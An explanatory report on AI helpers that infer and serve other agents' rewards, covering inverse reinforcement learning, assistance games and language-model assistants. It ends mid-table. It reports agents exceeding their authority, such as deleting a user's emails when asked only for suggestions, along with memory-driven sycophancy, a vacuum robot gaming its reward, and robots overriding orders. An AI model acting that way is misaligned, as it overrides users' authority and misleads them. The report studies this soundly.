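# AI agents that act on the inferred intrinsic rewards of others

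## What does it mean to act on another agent's intrinsic reward?

An agent that acts on the inferred intrinsic rewards of others is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that works out what someone else finds rewarding and tries to bring about more of it. Most AI systems follow instructions or pursue a goal that a designer wrote down, but this kind has to infer its goal, either by watching what the other does or by working out what its own reward would be in the same position. The agent that helps is called the *helper*, and the person, animal or artificial agent whose reward it tries to serve is called the *recipient*.

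In *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), a simulated agent tried to raise the sum of its own reward and a second agent's reward. It didn't receive the second agent's reward, so it had to infer that agent's values. The second agent did almost as well as when the first could read its reward directly. Later helper agents are more elaborate, but most still run in simulations such as grid worlds, small games, and a cartoon kitchen.

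### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

These agents come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The example of a hungry man is enough to introduce the field's terms.

Walter comes home to an empty fridge. He is the *agent*, the one who makes decisions. The *state* is everything about his situation that affects what happens next, including how hungry he is, what the fridge holds, and how late it is. He has two possible *actions*, ordering a takeaway or cooking a stew. *Reward* is a number for how good the immediate result is, and the *reward function* is the rule that assigns this number to each situation and action. Suppose the takeaway gives him a reward of 4 tonight. The stew gives him 2, because he has to chop onions first. But it also provides leftovers, which give him 4 tomorrow.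 If he orders the takeaway, he will have toast tomorrow, which gives him 1.

A *policy* is Walter's rule for choosing an action in each state, for instance "cook whenever the fridge is empty". To compare policies, he has to add up rewards that arrive at different times, usually by *discounting* the later ones. A reward one step away is multiplied by γ, a reward two steps away by γ², and so on, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Over two evenings with γ = 0.9, ordering in comes to 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 4.9 and cooking comes to 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.6, so he should cook. With γ = 0.5, the totals are 4.5 and 4, so he should order. A *value function* gives the total discounted future reward an agent can expect from a situation or an action.

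In *inverse reinforcement learning*, an observer works backwards from what Walter does to infer his reward numbers. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the task as inferring people's preferences from their choices over time, assuming that people choose to maximise their expected reward. The method is useful when nobody can write the reward down. For example, travellers trade traffic against distance, hills and scenery in ways few of them could put into a formula. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips. Recommendations based on it improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

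The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls inferring rewards from behavior an ill-posed problem, since several reward functions can lead to the same best policy. If all of Walter's rewards were doubled, he would still cook. If he orders the takeaway, the observer cannot tell from that one evening whether he loves takeaway or just gives little weight to tomorrow.

### Request, behaviour, reward and welfare

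Walter now has a household robot that can cook for him. His sister Ruth visits on Friday. That morning, Walter asks the robot for a salad because he has resolved to eat less. In the evening, he eats two helpings of the casserole Ruth brought because she would be hurt if he left it. He would have enjoyed a plate of chips most. His doctor, who has found that he is low in vitamin D, would have given him mackerel, which he dislikes.

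Each of these four dinners has some claim to be the one that helps Walter. He asks for the salad, his behaviour points to the casserole, the chips would give him the highest reward, and the mackerel would do most for his *welfare*, meaning how well his life goes for him. On many evenings the same dinner would fit all four descriptions, and nobody would need to tell them apart. A helper that serves inferred reward has to distinguish them because it sees at most his request and his behaviour, but is trying to serve his reward, usually in the hope of improving his welfare.

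A careless observer first goes wrong when inferring reward from behaviour. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, call it "dangerously simplistic" to assume that actions directly reflect personal rewards, because the same act can come from a wish to help, harm or manipulate. For example, a guest who takes two helpings of casserole may seem to like casserole but mostly want to please the cook.

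Researchers use "reward" in two senses and do not always separate them. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), a reward is an agent's private signal of how good an experience was. In this sense, the chips have a reward for Walter whether or not he ever orders them. In inverse reinforcement learning, a reward function is any rule that makes the observed choices sensible. The two senses agree for a software agent that has learned its task well, because a programmer supplied the signal and training fitted the agent's behaviour to it. They may not agree for people, who sometimes choose things they then don't enjoy, because a reward function fitted to their choices will not capture the disappointment.

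Welfare is a further step away. Philosophers disagree about what it is, though most agree that people can be wrong about their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* gives the example of a woman who immerses herself in philosophy because she thinks its problems are important, and who would find it strange to hear that this work is part of her own well-being. Whether she is right depends on which theory of well-being is correct. If Walter's own testimony cannot settle what is good for him, then a reward value inferred from his dinners cannot either, at least without an argument that connects reward to welfare.

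### Two meanings of "intrinsic"

Suppose Walter would get a reward of 4 from eating chips and 2 from eating Ruth's casserole, counting only what happens to him. Ruth gets 5 if he eats her casserole and 0 if he doesn't. Walter acts as though half of her reward were his own, so he values the casserole at 2 + 0.5 × 5 = 4.5, which is more than the 4 he would get from the chips.

The 4 and the 2 are Walter's *intrinsic rewards*, which an agent gets from its own outcomes before it adds any concern for others. The 4.5 is his *effective reward*, the one he acts on, and the factor 0.5 is his *altruism level*. Villin and Dimitrakakis use these terms this way, and in their model an agent's intrinsic reward depends only on the state and that agent's own action.

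It matters whether a helper infers intrinsic or effective reward. If a robot takes the 4.5 to mean that Walter likes casserole, it will cook one next Friday, when Ruth is away, and Walter will get 2 when he could have had 4. If the robot serves both Walter and Ruth and adds up their effective rewards, it will also count Ruth's pleasure one and a half times, once for her and half through Walter. The case for using intrinsic reward is even stronger when the recipient bears a grudge. Someone with a negative altruism level gains effective reward from another person's loss, so a helper that tried to raise that reward would be helping to harm the other person.

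In reinforcement learning, "intrinsic" usually means something else. An agent that only repeats what has worked before never finds anything better, so designers often add a bonus for exploring. The literature calls this bonus an intrinsic reward and the drive behind it *intrinsic motivation*. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) covers three common kinds: novelty, information gain (learning how the environment responds) and *empowerment*, a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence its own future. The reward for the actual task is called *extrinsic*. In the standard method that *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes, the designer adds the two rewards together with a weight between 0 and 1. This looks like Walter's sum, but the weight here balances curiosity against the task, and there is no second agent.

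In the curiosity sense, Walter's intrinsic reward would be the small thrill of trying a new restaurant, and the pleasure of the food would be extrinsic. In this report's sense, the pleasure of the food is intrinsic, and Ruth's pleasure is added to it. A curiosity bonus is a tool, and it can be a bad one. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that may ring one day. At startup the agent can choose a mode that reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, or a mode that keeps a display of random digits and colours running. The paper proves that agents maximising certain bonuses for rare observations, surprise or empowerment choose the display, and so miss the one thing worth learning at startup. A designer who sees this can change the bonus, but a helper is not free to change the recipient's intrinsic reward,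 because that reward is what the helper is trying to find out.

Researchers who study concern for others also use "intrinsic" inconsistently. Mohamed and colleagues treat an agent's concern for its peers as an intrinsic reward that the designer gives it, whereas Villin and Dimitrakakis use the word to exclude that concern. The helpers in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021) are "intrinsically motivated" to widen other agents' choices, and they do so without inferring anyone's reward.

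### Altruism as a motive and as a weight

Philosophers define altruism by its motive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an act is altruistic when a person does it out of a desire to benefit someone else for that person's sake. Altruism need not involve sacrifice. A man who is too ill to use his theatre ticket acts from pure altruism if he rings the box office so that somebody else can have the seat. The motive may also be mixed, as when a driver slows down near children both because she cares about them and because she fears prosecution. The encyclopedia reserves a separate, *strong* sense of the word for acts that a person does despite expecting to lose some well-being. A looser usage covers any behaviour that benefits others, whatever the motive, such as a mother bear risking her life for her cubs.

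Engineers turn the looser usage into a number. Villin and Dimitrakakis take their scale from Jack Sawyer, who in 1966 proposed measuring altruism as the weight a person puts on the welfare of others relative to their own. A weight of 0 is plain self-interest. At 1, an agent values another's outcome as much as its own, and below 0 it prefers to see the other do badly, which is roughly what philosophers mean by malice. This definition is convenient because one can estimate the weight from data or set it by hand in a machine, but it leaves out a good deal.

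The weight an agent gives to another's reward does not show for whose sake the agent acts. An old argument holds that nobody is ever truly altruistic because all desire works like hunger. A hungry person wants food only for the satisfaction of having eaten, and I want you to be pleased only for the glow I will get from it. A machine that raises your reward because your reward is a term in its own total seems to fit this picture. But according to the encyclopedia, many desires are not like hunger. A parent who saves money so that the children will prosper long after the parent's death is aiming at something the parent will never feel. The weighted sum is the same whether a helper resembles the hungry person or the parent. The two kinds of helper would act differently if they found a way to raise their own estimate of the recipient's reward without doing anything for the recipient.

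An altruism level inferred from behavior also doesn't distinguish concern for others from other motives, such as duty. Someone who returns a borrowed book on time because they promised to is acting morally, but out of duty rather than concern for the lender's good. An observer who sees only that the borrower took some trouble to return the book could still fit a positive altruism level to that behavior.

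Sawyer put the weight on other people's welfare, and philosophers also take altruism to aim at well-being. Villin and Dimitrakakis instead put it on other agents' intrinsic reward. This substitution is harmless for simulated cooks, who have nothing at stake beyond the points they score. It matters for Walter, whose intrinsic reward favors chips even though mackerel would be better for him.

### The proposal and its three steps

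The proposal is to estimate the recipient's reward and then choose actions that raise it. Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues (2022), in *Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built a version whose steps are easy to follow. Their learning agent shares a small simulated world with an independent agent that follows a fixed policy. The learner can observe the other agent's states and actions but not its rewards.

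The learner first applies inverse reinforcement learning to the other agent's moves to estimate that agent's reward function. It then takes a weighted average of its own reward and the estimated one. Finally, it acts on this combined reward by learning a policy to maximise its discounted sum, as any reinforcement learner would with an ordinary reward.

Researchers have worked on these steps separately. Mohamed and colleagues relate the first two to a distinction from psychology between cognitive empathy (estimating how another is doing) and motivational empathy (caring about it enough to help). An agent can have the first without the second. *Artificial Empathy* (Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan, 2026) describes its present system as purely epistemic. The system tries to identify which part of a scene is an agent and what that agent is after, and the paper leaves combining the result with the system's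 own policy for future work. Such a system could also be used to deceive people, so whether its knowledge serves the recipient depends on the weighing step, which is easy to change. In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019), a single selfishness setting controls the weighing. Near 1 the agent is an ordinary self-interested learner, and near 0 it tries to maximise only what it believes to be the other's reward.

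Suppose Walter's robot has its selfishness set to 0, gets every step right, and has only Walter to look after. It recognizes that neither the salad he asked for nor the casserole he ate for Ruth's sake is what he finds most rewarding. It infers that chips have an intrinsic reward of 4 for him and fries them, which leaves his vitamin D level unchanged.

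## Why act on inferred rewards and not on what people ask for?

Walter asked for a salad, so a robot that fries him chips needs a justification. The usual one is that a request is a poor record of what someone wants. It leaves things out. Walter, for example, doesn't mention that Ruth's flowers should stay out of the salad. A request may also be badly worded. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to keep dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. And sometimes a request is a mistake. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) points out that a self-driving car should not give way to a child who switches on manual mode by accident, though it should give way to an owner who takes over because the car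 is going too fast in the snow.

A helper that follows requests literally fails in all these cases, however capable it is, but one that infers what the person wanted could succeed if it guesses well. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, developed much of the theory of such helpers.

### Treating a stated reward as evidence

A reward function is the most precise request anyone can give a reinforcement learner, and even that can be wrong. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, not as the definition of it. Its method infers what the designer wants from the written reward and the environment they had in mind when they wrote it, whereas inverse reinforcement learning works from what people do.

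In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target across dirt and grass, keeping off the grass where it can. It doesn't occur to her that the robot might one day meet lava. The robot assumes that Alice is a decent but imperfect designer:

probability that Alice writes a given reward ∝ exp(β × the true reward it would earn in her test environment)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how reliable a designer Alice is. The formula means that Alice tends to write rewards that would have worked well in the places she was thinking of. The robot then uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, to infer the reward she meant from the one she wrote.

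Suppose Alice's test ground has two routes to the target, one over six squares of dirt and the other over four squares of grass. She writes a reward of −1 for each dirt square and −2 for each grass square, so the robot takes the dirt route (−6 against −8). Beforehand, the robot thinks it equally likely that her true reward for a grass square is −2 or −1. If it is −1, the grass route is better (−4 against −6), and Alice wrote a bad reward. Suppose she was choosing between a reward that leads over dirt and one that leads over grass, with β = 1. The chance that she picks the one that leads over dirt is e⁻⁶/(e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁸), about 88 percent, if her true reward for grass is −2, and about 12 percent if it is −1. After seeing her choice, the robot is therefore 88 percent sure that her true reward for grass is −2.

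It learns nothing about lava. Alice's reward gives lava a 0, but her test ground contained none, so the reward would have worked equally well there whatever she thought of lava. If the robot started out thinking that −10, 0 and +10 were equally likely, it still does. Now it finds a shortcut to the target:

| True value of a lava square | Shortcut (two dirt, one lava) | Detour (six dirt) |
|---|---|---|
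| −10 | −12 | −6 |
| 0 | −2 | −6 |
| +10 | 8 | −6 |

A robot that takes Alice literally uses the middle row and drives into the lava. So does a robot that averages over the three rows, because the shortcut's average of −2 is higher than the detour's. The robot therefore has to be cautious as well as uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have it choose the route with the best worst case, which is the detour.

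They tested this in simulated grids where lava covered 5 percent of the map. Robots using inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally, even when they had no sensor for lava and saw each square only as 50 raw numbers. Every method did worse when Alice's reward relied on a terrain classifier that could mistake lava for the target. The rewards in these tests were simple weighted sums, and the method can't be expected to work unless something close to the true reward is among the candidates. The bottom row of the table shows another drawback. A robot that avoids everything its designer didn't foresee will also avoid a pot of gold, so the researchers suggest that it ask the designer.

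We can read Walter's request for a salad the same way. He made it in the morning, when there was no casserole, so it is good evidence of what he wants for an ordinary dinner but weak evidence of what he wants for dinner with Ruth.

### Assistance games

Alice plays no further part once she has written her reward. In an *assistance game*, also called *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, the person and the helper act side by side, and the helper goes on learning. The game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined in 2016 runs as follows:

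1. Chance draws a starting state and a number (or list of numbers) θ, which fixes the reward function. Both players know how likely each θ was beforehand.
2. The human sees θ. The robot does not.
3. At each step both players see the state and choose an action, and each sees what the other did.
4. The reward function scores both players identically, so whatever is good for the human is good for the robot.
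5. The robot updates its probabilities for θ in light of what the human did, and play continues.

The robot always aims to maximise the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be. If it copied Walter's reward function as its own, it would learn from observing his mornings to get coffee for itself, whereas in an assistance game it learns to bring coffee to him. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that the robot can play optimally using only the current state and its current probabilities for θ, without remembering the whole history.

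In one worked example, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1 and the robot starts with no idea of its value. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the human makes two staples whenever θ is below one third, and one of each when θ is in the middle third. If the robot sees two staples, it infers that θ is between 0 and one third and uses the average, one sixth. Ninety staples are then worth 90 × 5/6 = 75 and the mixed batch only 50, so the robot makes staples.

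The human's first move therefore both produces supplies and informs the robot, and the best move for one purpose may not be the best for the other. Suppose a human has θ = 0.49, so she likes staples slightly more. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and one of each is worth 1.00. If she makes two staples, a robot that expects people to do what is best at the moment will make 90 more staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, it will make the mixed batch, worth 50. She should therefore give up 0.02 now to gain 4.1 later. In the best joint solution, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

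Her teaching and the robot's learning both follow from the shared reward, without anyone having programmed them. But they complicate the robot's inference, because the same action can mean different things coming from different people. One of each means that θ is exactly 0.5 if it comes from someone who only ever maximises the immediate reward, but anything in that wider range if it comes from someone who is teaching. What the robot should conclude from one action therefore depends on the human's entire policy, which *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes as a distinctive feature of assistance games.

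In a navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward functions, robots learned more from demonstrations designed to teach than from those of an expert who went straight to the best spot and stayed there. But the simulated teachers knew how their robot would interpret their demonstrations, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that real people cannot be programmed to follow an agreed strategy.

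*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) makes a deeper, philosophical objection that these robots assume a person has a reward function and are uncertain only about which one it is. If liberty, loyalty and mercy have no common measure, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin held, then the θ that the robot is looking for does not exist. The argument has little force when the reward covers only paperclips and staples, and much more when the robot is supposed to serve a person's whole life.

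### AssistanceZero

Until recently, assistance games were mostly tiny, with around ten or fewer possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, set in a version of the building game Minecraft on an 11 × 10 × 10 grid of blocks. The human has a blueprint of a house that the assistant cannot see. Both players get +1 for every block placed or removed correctly and −1 for every mistake.

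A standard reinforcement learning method, PPO, failed at this. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Even after careful tuning, it built only 7 percent of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues concluded that it was struggling to learn both the goal and how to act on it at the same time from a noisy signal. Their own method separates these tasks. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the human will do next. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go, uses those predictions to try out sequences of moves before choosing one.

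Training takes far more games than people could play, so the assistant practised with a simulated human. Models based on the assumption that people act almost optimally predicted real players poorly and built houses much faster than they did. The researchers settled on a model that imitates recorded play by five people and adds some planning.

With that simulated human, the assistant built 26 percent of the house and cut the human's block actions from 245 to 179. For comparison, the researchers trained another assistant to imitate an expert human helper, much as companies fine-tune chatbots on examples of good answers. That assistant built 3 percent of the house and saved the human 4 actions.

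The researchers then recruited 16 people. Each built the same house once for practice, then four more times in random order: alone, with each of the two AI assistants, and with an expert human. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert. They were most impressed by how it responded to corrections. When a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed the others of the same kind.

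This is the best evidence that the approach can work with real people, but it covers only one kind of inference. The participants did not choose their houses, and the designers knew the form of the reward in advance, so the assistant only had to infer the blueprint. Nobody tested whether it could discover what a person would enjoy building. The assistant's scoring also has to be designed carefully. When the researchers rewarded a PPO assistant only for its own blocks, they noted that this could be dangerous, since such an assistant might gain by stopping the human from building.

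### When a helper should disobey

The Minecraft players gave their assistant no orders to override. Milli and colleagues studied a robot that does receive orders. In each round, a human who knows the reward function orders an action, and the robot either obeys or does something else. The human is *noisily rational*, meaning they are more likely to order better actions but sometimes make mistakes. The robot estimates the reward function from all the orders so far and takes the action that looks best. The researchers compare it with a robot that always obeys, and call the difference in expected reward the *autonomy advantage*.

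They prove that this advantage is never negative if the robot's model of the human is correct and it makes the best use of the evidence. This is because the robot can always obey, and it departs from an order only when earlier orders suggest that this one was a mistake. The advantage is zero throughout only if the human never makes mistakes. The more mistakes a person makes, the larger the eventual advantage, but it takes longer to reach because the orders are also noisier evidence. A robot that always obeys can never do better than the person giving the orders, so any advantage requires some disobedience.

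All of this depends on the model being correct. Suppose Walter's robot describes dinners by only two features, taste and ease of preparation. Chips score 1 on both, soup scores 0 on both, and mackerel scores −1 on both. Whatever weights Walter gives the two features, soup is never the single best choice, because either chips beat it, mackerel beats it, or all three tie. So when Walter has a sore throat and orders soup, the robot can't explain the order and treats it as a mistake, however often he repeats it.

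Simulations showed the same pattern. Robots that lacked features the human cared about were less obedient than they should have been, and could do worse than a robot that simply obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than necessary but still did better than one that simply obeyed. A designer who is unsure what matters to people should therefore err on the side of including extra features in the model.

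Milli and colleagues also propose a way for the robot to detect when its model is missing something. The robot obeys for a trial period, which lasts ten orders in their simulations. For each order, it infers the reward function that best explains that order alone, then checks whether acting on that reward function would have led it to obey. A robot with an adequate model should nearly always pass this check, since almost any single order makes sense under some reward function. If the robot often fails, people are giving orders that its model cannot explain, and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, this check helped robots whose models had missing features and did not harm the others.

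The paper concludes that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now. That seems right, because the theorem supports disobedience only under a condition that no model of a real person is likely to meet. Even with a complete list of features, it would remain unclear how much behaviour can reveal about the weights. A related model, the off-switch game, covers the special case of an order to shut down and belongs with the remedies for error.

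### The objection from autonomy

A helper that knew exactly what someone wanted could still wrong them. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Emily, who asks an AI agent to suggest emails she could archive or delete. While making the list, the agent also archives several threads and deletes a few messages. Emily checks and finds that only promotions are gone. The outcome is fine, but she had asked only for suggestions. Zhang and colleagues draw on the law of agency, under which someone who acts for another must stay within the authority they were given. Exceeding that authority damages the relationship even if no harm follows.

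Paternalism is overriding a person's choice for that person's own good. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) counts it as unjustified paternalism when someone designs or buys an AI product to assist a person without understanding the goals and values that make up that person's idea of a good life. If an AI system puts people's long-term flourishing ahead of what they say they want, someone has to decide what flourishing is. *Positive Alignment* (2026) raises the question of whether that should be the individual, a community, a company or a democratic institution.

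Some people object even to an AI making inferences about them. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), researchers showed ChatGPT users what a model could infer about them from their chat histories. Depending on the context, users wanted to prevent such inferences, correct them or restrict how they were used.

A helper that serves intrinsic reward may also disregard motives that a person identifies with. Walter ate the casserole for his sister Ruth's sake. A robot has a good technical reason to subtract his concern for her and serve what is left, since this avoids counting Ruth twice. But Walter may well think that being kind to her expresses who he is better than his taste for chips does.

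The best reply is that no helper can avoid inference. As *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out, users rarely list which actions are off-limits, so an agent has to infer the limits from context. An agent that recognizes that Emily wanted suggestions and not deletions has inferred what she wants. On this view, the agent that tidied her inbox inferred too little. Assistance games can also represent the wish to decide for oneself, because their reward may depend on who does something as well as on the result. If Emily minds having others delete her emails, that is part of θ, and a robot that has learned θ won't delete them.

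This answers the complaint about help without understanding, but it doesn't fully answer Emily's. It treats her authority over her inbox as one more quantity in the sum, so a large enough benefit would outweigh it, and it leaves the helper to judge when that has happened. In the law of agency, by contrast, expecting a good result doesn't give an agent permission to act. Approval isn't always enough either. Spizzirri describes an assistant that becomes so good at winning trust that people agree to things they would otherwise have refused.

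A more modest case for inference remains. A helper can use it to fill gaps in a request and to notice when a request looks like a mistake. When its guess conflicts with something the person has clearly said, it should mention the conflict and let the person decide. For example, Walter's robot could mention the chips and then make the salad.

### What language-model assistants do

Chatbots and other assistants built on large language models must now constantly choose between following a request and acting on what the user seems to want. They seldom compute a reward function. Instead, they guess at unstated preferences from the conversation, stored notes about the user or the task itself. This makes them a looser test of acting on inferred rewards, but they have many more users.

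Language models can infer unstated preferences to a degree. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025), models could generally uncover a simulated user's hidden preferences through conversation, though their success varied a good deal with the task. In *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026), models followed preferences noticeably less well when users implied them, for example through their style or comments on past experiences, than when users stated them outright.

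A correct guess about what a user likes can also do harm when an assistant applies it where it isn't relevant. Many assistants now keep a memory of users' preferences. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests whether they bring up this information when they shouldn't, and assistants with memory scored between 26 and 61 percent lower than the same assistants without it. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) found that memory also increased *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The failure rate rose from 19 percent without memory to between about 37 and 45 percent with it. The assistants treated a user's past beliefs as preferences to satisfy, even when the task called for a balanced answer.

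Agents that can act sometimes do more than anyone asked. Zhang and colleagues ran 6,864 trials of tasks based on real incidents like Emily's, and agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 percent of them. The rate was similar whether the overstep had directly harmful consequences (17.9 percent) or not (20.8 percent). Having the models reason for longer made almost no difference.

Only some of that overreach comes from guessing what users want. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) isolated this kind by continuing real coding sessions with a simulated user who asked only "how" and "why" questions, such as why a piece of code was slow, and checking whether the agent changed something. Of three recent models, Kimi K3 made such changes most often, at about twice the rate of the next. But serious overreach was rare. Across all their scenarios,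 the three models averaged between 1.38 and 1.53 on a scale from 1 (least concerning) to 10.

Instead of guessing what people want, an agent can ask them. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of whether assistants support their users' control over their own affairs, gives credit for asking a clarifying question when a request lacks crucial information. In the trials by Zhang and colleagues, agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped 14.0 percent of the time, compared with 21.6 percent for agents that didn't. This is a correlation, and agents that ask may also be more careful in other ways.

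Questions take up people's time, however, so an assistant needs a way to tell when to ask. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) derive a rule from assistance games in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. Suppose Walter's robot thinks there is a 70 percent chance that he wants the salad and a 30 percent chance that he'd rather have chips, and that the right dinner is worth 4 to him and the wrong one 1. Making the salad at once is worth 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.1 on average. Asking first guarantees the right dinner, worth 4, so the robot should ask if the inconvenience to Walter is less than the difference, 0.9. Even if it is very unsure what colour of plate he prefers, it should not ask if the colour makes no difference to how much he enjoys the meal. It also has less reason to ask if he can easily correct a wrong guess afterwards.

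The researchers had a language model estimate these quantities in simulated cooking tasks, where each user had hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk. The model satisfied 56 to 59 percent of these preferences, compared with 44 percent for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. In a separate question-answering test, ordinary reasoning models asked for fewer clarifications when given more reasoning effort. They seemed to use the extra effort to better answer the question as they had interpreted it.

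The users in those experiments were also language models. The few studies with people suggest that what an assistant asks matters. In the human study in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), an assistant trained to ask better questions came closer to the result people had in mind than the untrained version did. It also generated about half as much text in total, because its internal reasoning was much shorter, though the text users saw was slightly longer. In *ProAgent* (2025), 20 people went about their day with assistants that offered help unprompted. They welcomed concrete information such as arrival times and price comparisons, but often felt needlessly interrupted when an assistant only asked whether they needed help.

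## How can an agent infer another's reward and weigh it against its own?

The robots in assistance games have no goals of their own to weigh against the recipient's. A robot with other work to do has to estimate the recipient's reward and decide how much it should count. Senadeera and colleagues' sympathy framework does both in small games where the helper has its own task to finish.

In experiments, understanding a partner was not enough to make agents help it. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026), agents that could model their partner but gave its payoffs no weight did not start to cooperate. In Yoshida and Man's *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), simulated agents had to keep their own internal state in balance. Agents that could observe a partner's distress helped only when that distress also affected their own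 well-being.

Giving the recipient all the weight can also go wrong. In *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018), people rated how considerate another car was of their goals and gave the lowest ratings to a self-driving car that served only the human's reward. Even after the human had changed lanes and the way was clear, this car did not merge into its own lane, and its movements looked random.

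### From moves to rewards

In the sympathy framework, the helper and the recipient take turns. The helper assumes that the recipient's reward is a weighted sum over a list of events, such as eating a pellet or opening a door. It estimates the weights using a method that Klein, Piot and colleagues (2013) introduced in *A cascaded supervised learning approach to inverse reinforcement learning*. The method splits the problem into two ordinary prediction tasks.

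In the first, a neural network learns to predict the recipient's next move. It gives each action *a* in state *s* a score Q(s, a) and turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of action a in state s = exp(Q(s, a)) ÷ the sum of exp(Q) over all actions in s

Training raises the scores of the moves the recipient makes. *Around Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Score-based Classification* points out that these scores resemble a value function, which also ranks an agent's best action highest. The method therefore treats the scores as the recipient's value function.

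The second task uses the Bellman equation, which states that the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards. Rearranged, it gives the reward:

reward for action a in state s = Q(s, a) − γ × (the highest Q in the next state)

If "forward" scores 9, the best move in the next state scores 5, and γ = 0.9, the reward for moving forward is 9 − 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The helper calculates this reward for many observed moves and finds the event weights that best fit the results.

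Klein and colleagues show that the recipient's policy is close to optimal for the reward this method finds. So the reward explains the behaviour, but it may not be the recipient's own. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) explains why. Adding the same number to every score in a state leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. If we add 10 to all the scores in the first state above, the network predicts the same moves, but the reward for moving forward rises to 14.5. The paper removes this ambiguity by fixing some rewards in advance, for example by setting the reward for doing nothing to 0. The sympathy framework doesn't fix any rewards and relies instead on the short list of events to narrow the possibilities.

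The inferred weights also come out in arbitrary units. To put them on the helper's scale, the framework multiplies them by

L = (sum of the helper's own weights) ÷ (sum of the inferred weights), ignoring minus signs

In the framework's version of Pacman, the helper's weights are +10, +100, +50, −500 and −1, and their absolute values add up to 661. If the absolute values of the inferred weights add up to 6.61, the helper multiplies each inferred weight by 100 so that the two totals match. The designers' decision to match the totals is a moral choice as well as a technical one.

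Any method that combines two agents' rewards needs some common scale. The agents in *Empathic Autonomous Agents* (Kampik, Nieves and Lindgren, 2019) know each other's utilities from the start, but they still need a shared system of values to compare those utilities. In one example, two vehicles reach a bottleneck. If the slower one waits, it scores 0.9 on the shared scale and the faster one scores 1. If the faster one waits, it scores 0.8 and the slower one scores 1. The agents multiply the two scores for each outcome and choose the higher product, so the slower vehicle waits (0.9 against 0.8). Multiplying favours outcomes in which neither agent does badly, whereas the sympathy framework adds the agents' rewards.

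### Setting the weight

The helper learns from a *sympathetic reward*:

R_symp = β × R + (1 − β) × L × R_other

R is the helper's own reward, R_other is the recipient's inferred reward, and β is a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how selfish the helper is. Earlier methods kept β constant. *Empathetic Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Senadeera, 2022) calls this a key limitation because the helper cannot adapt to its situation.

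A constant weight can also be hard to choose. In *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018) trained a Pacman agent to switch between a policy that maximised its score and one it had learned from games in which the player avoided eating ghosts. With a weight of up to 0.215 on the second policy's reward, the agent ate many ghosts. Above 0.22, it ate almost none.

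The sympathy framework instead calculates β afresh for each action:

β = sigmoid(c × ρ), where sigmoid(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here ρ compares how well off the two agents would be after the action. The helper subtracts its own best value in the next state from the recipient's, then divides by the largest absolute gap that any of its available actions could produce. This should keep ρ between −1 and 1. The designer sets c, which controls how strongly ρ affects β.

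Suppose Pacman is the helper, a ghost is the recipient, and c = 2:

| Pacman's move | Ghost's value afterwards | Pacman's value afterwards | ρ | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
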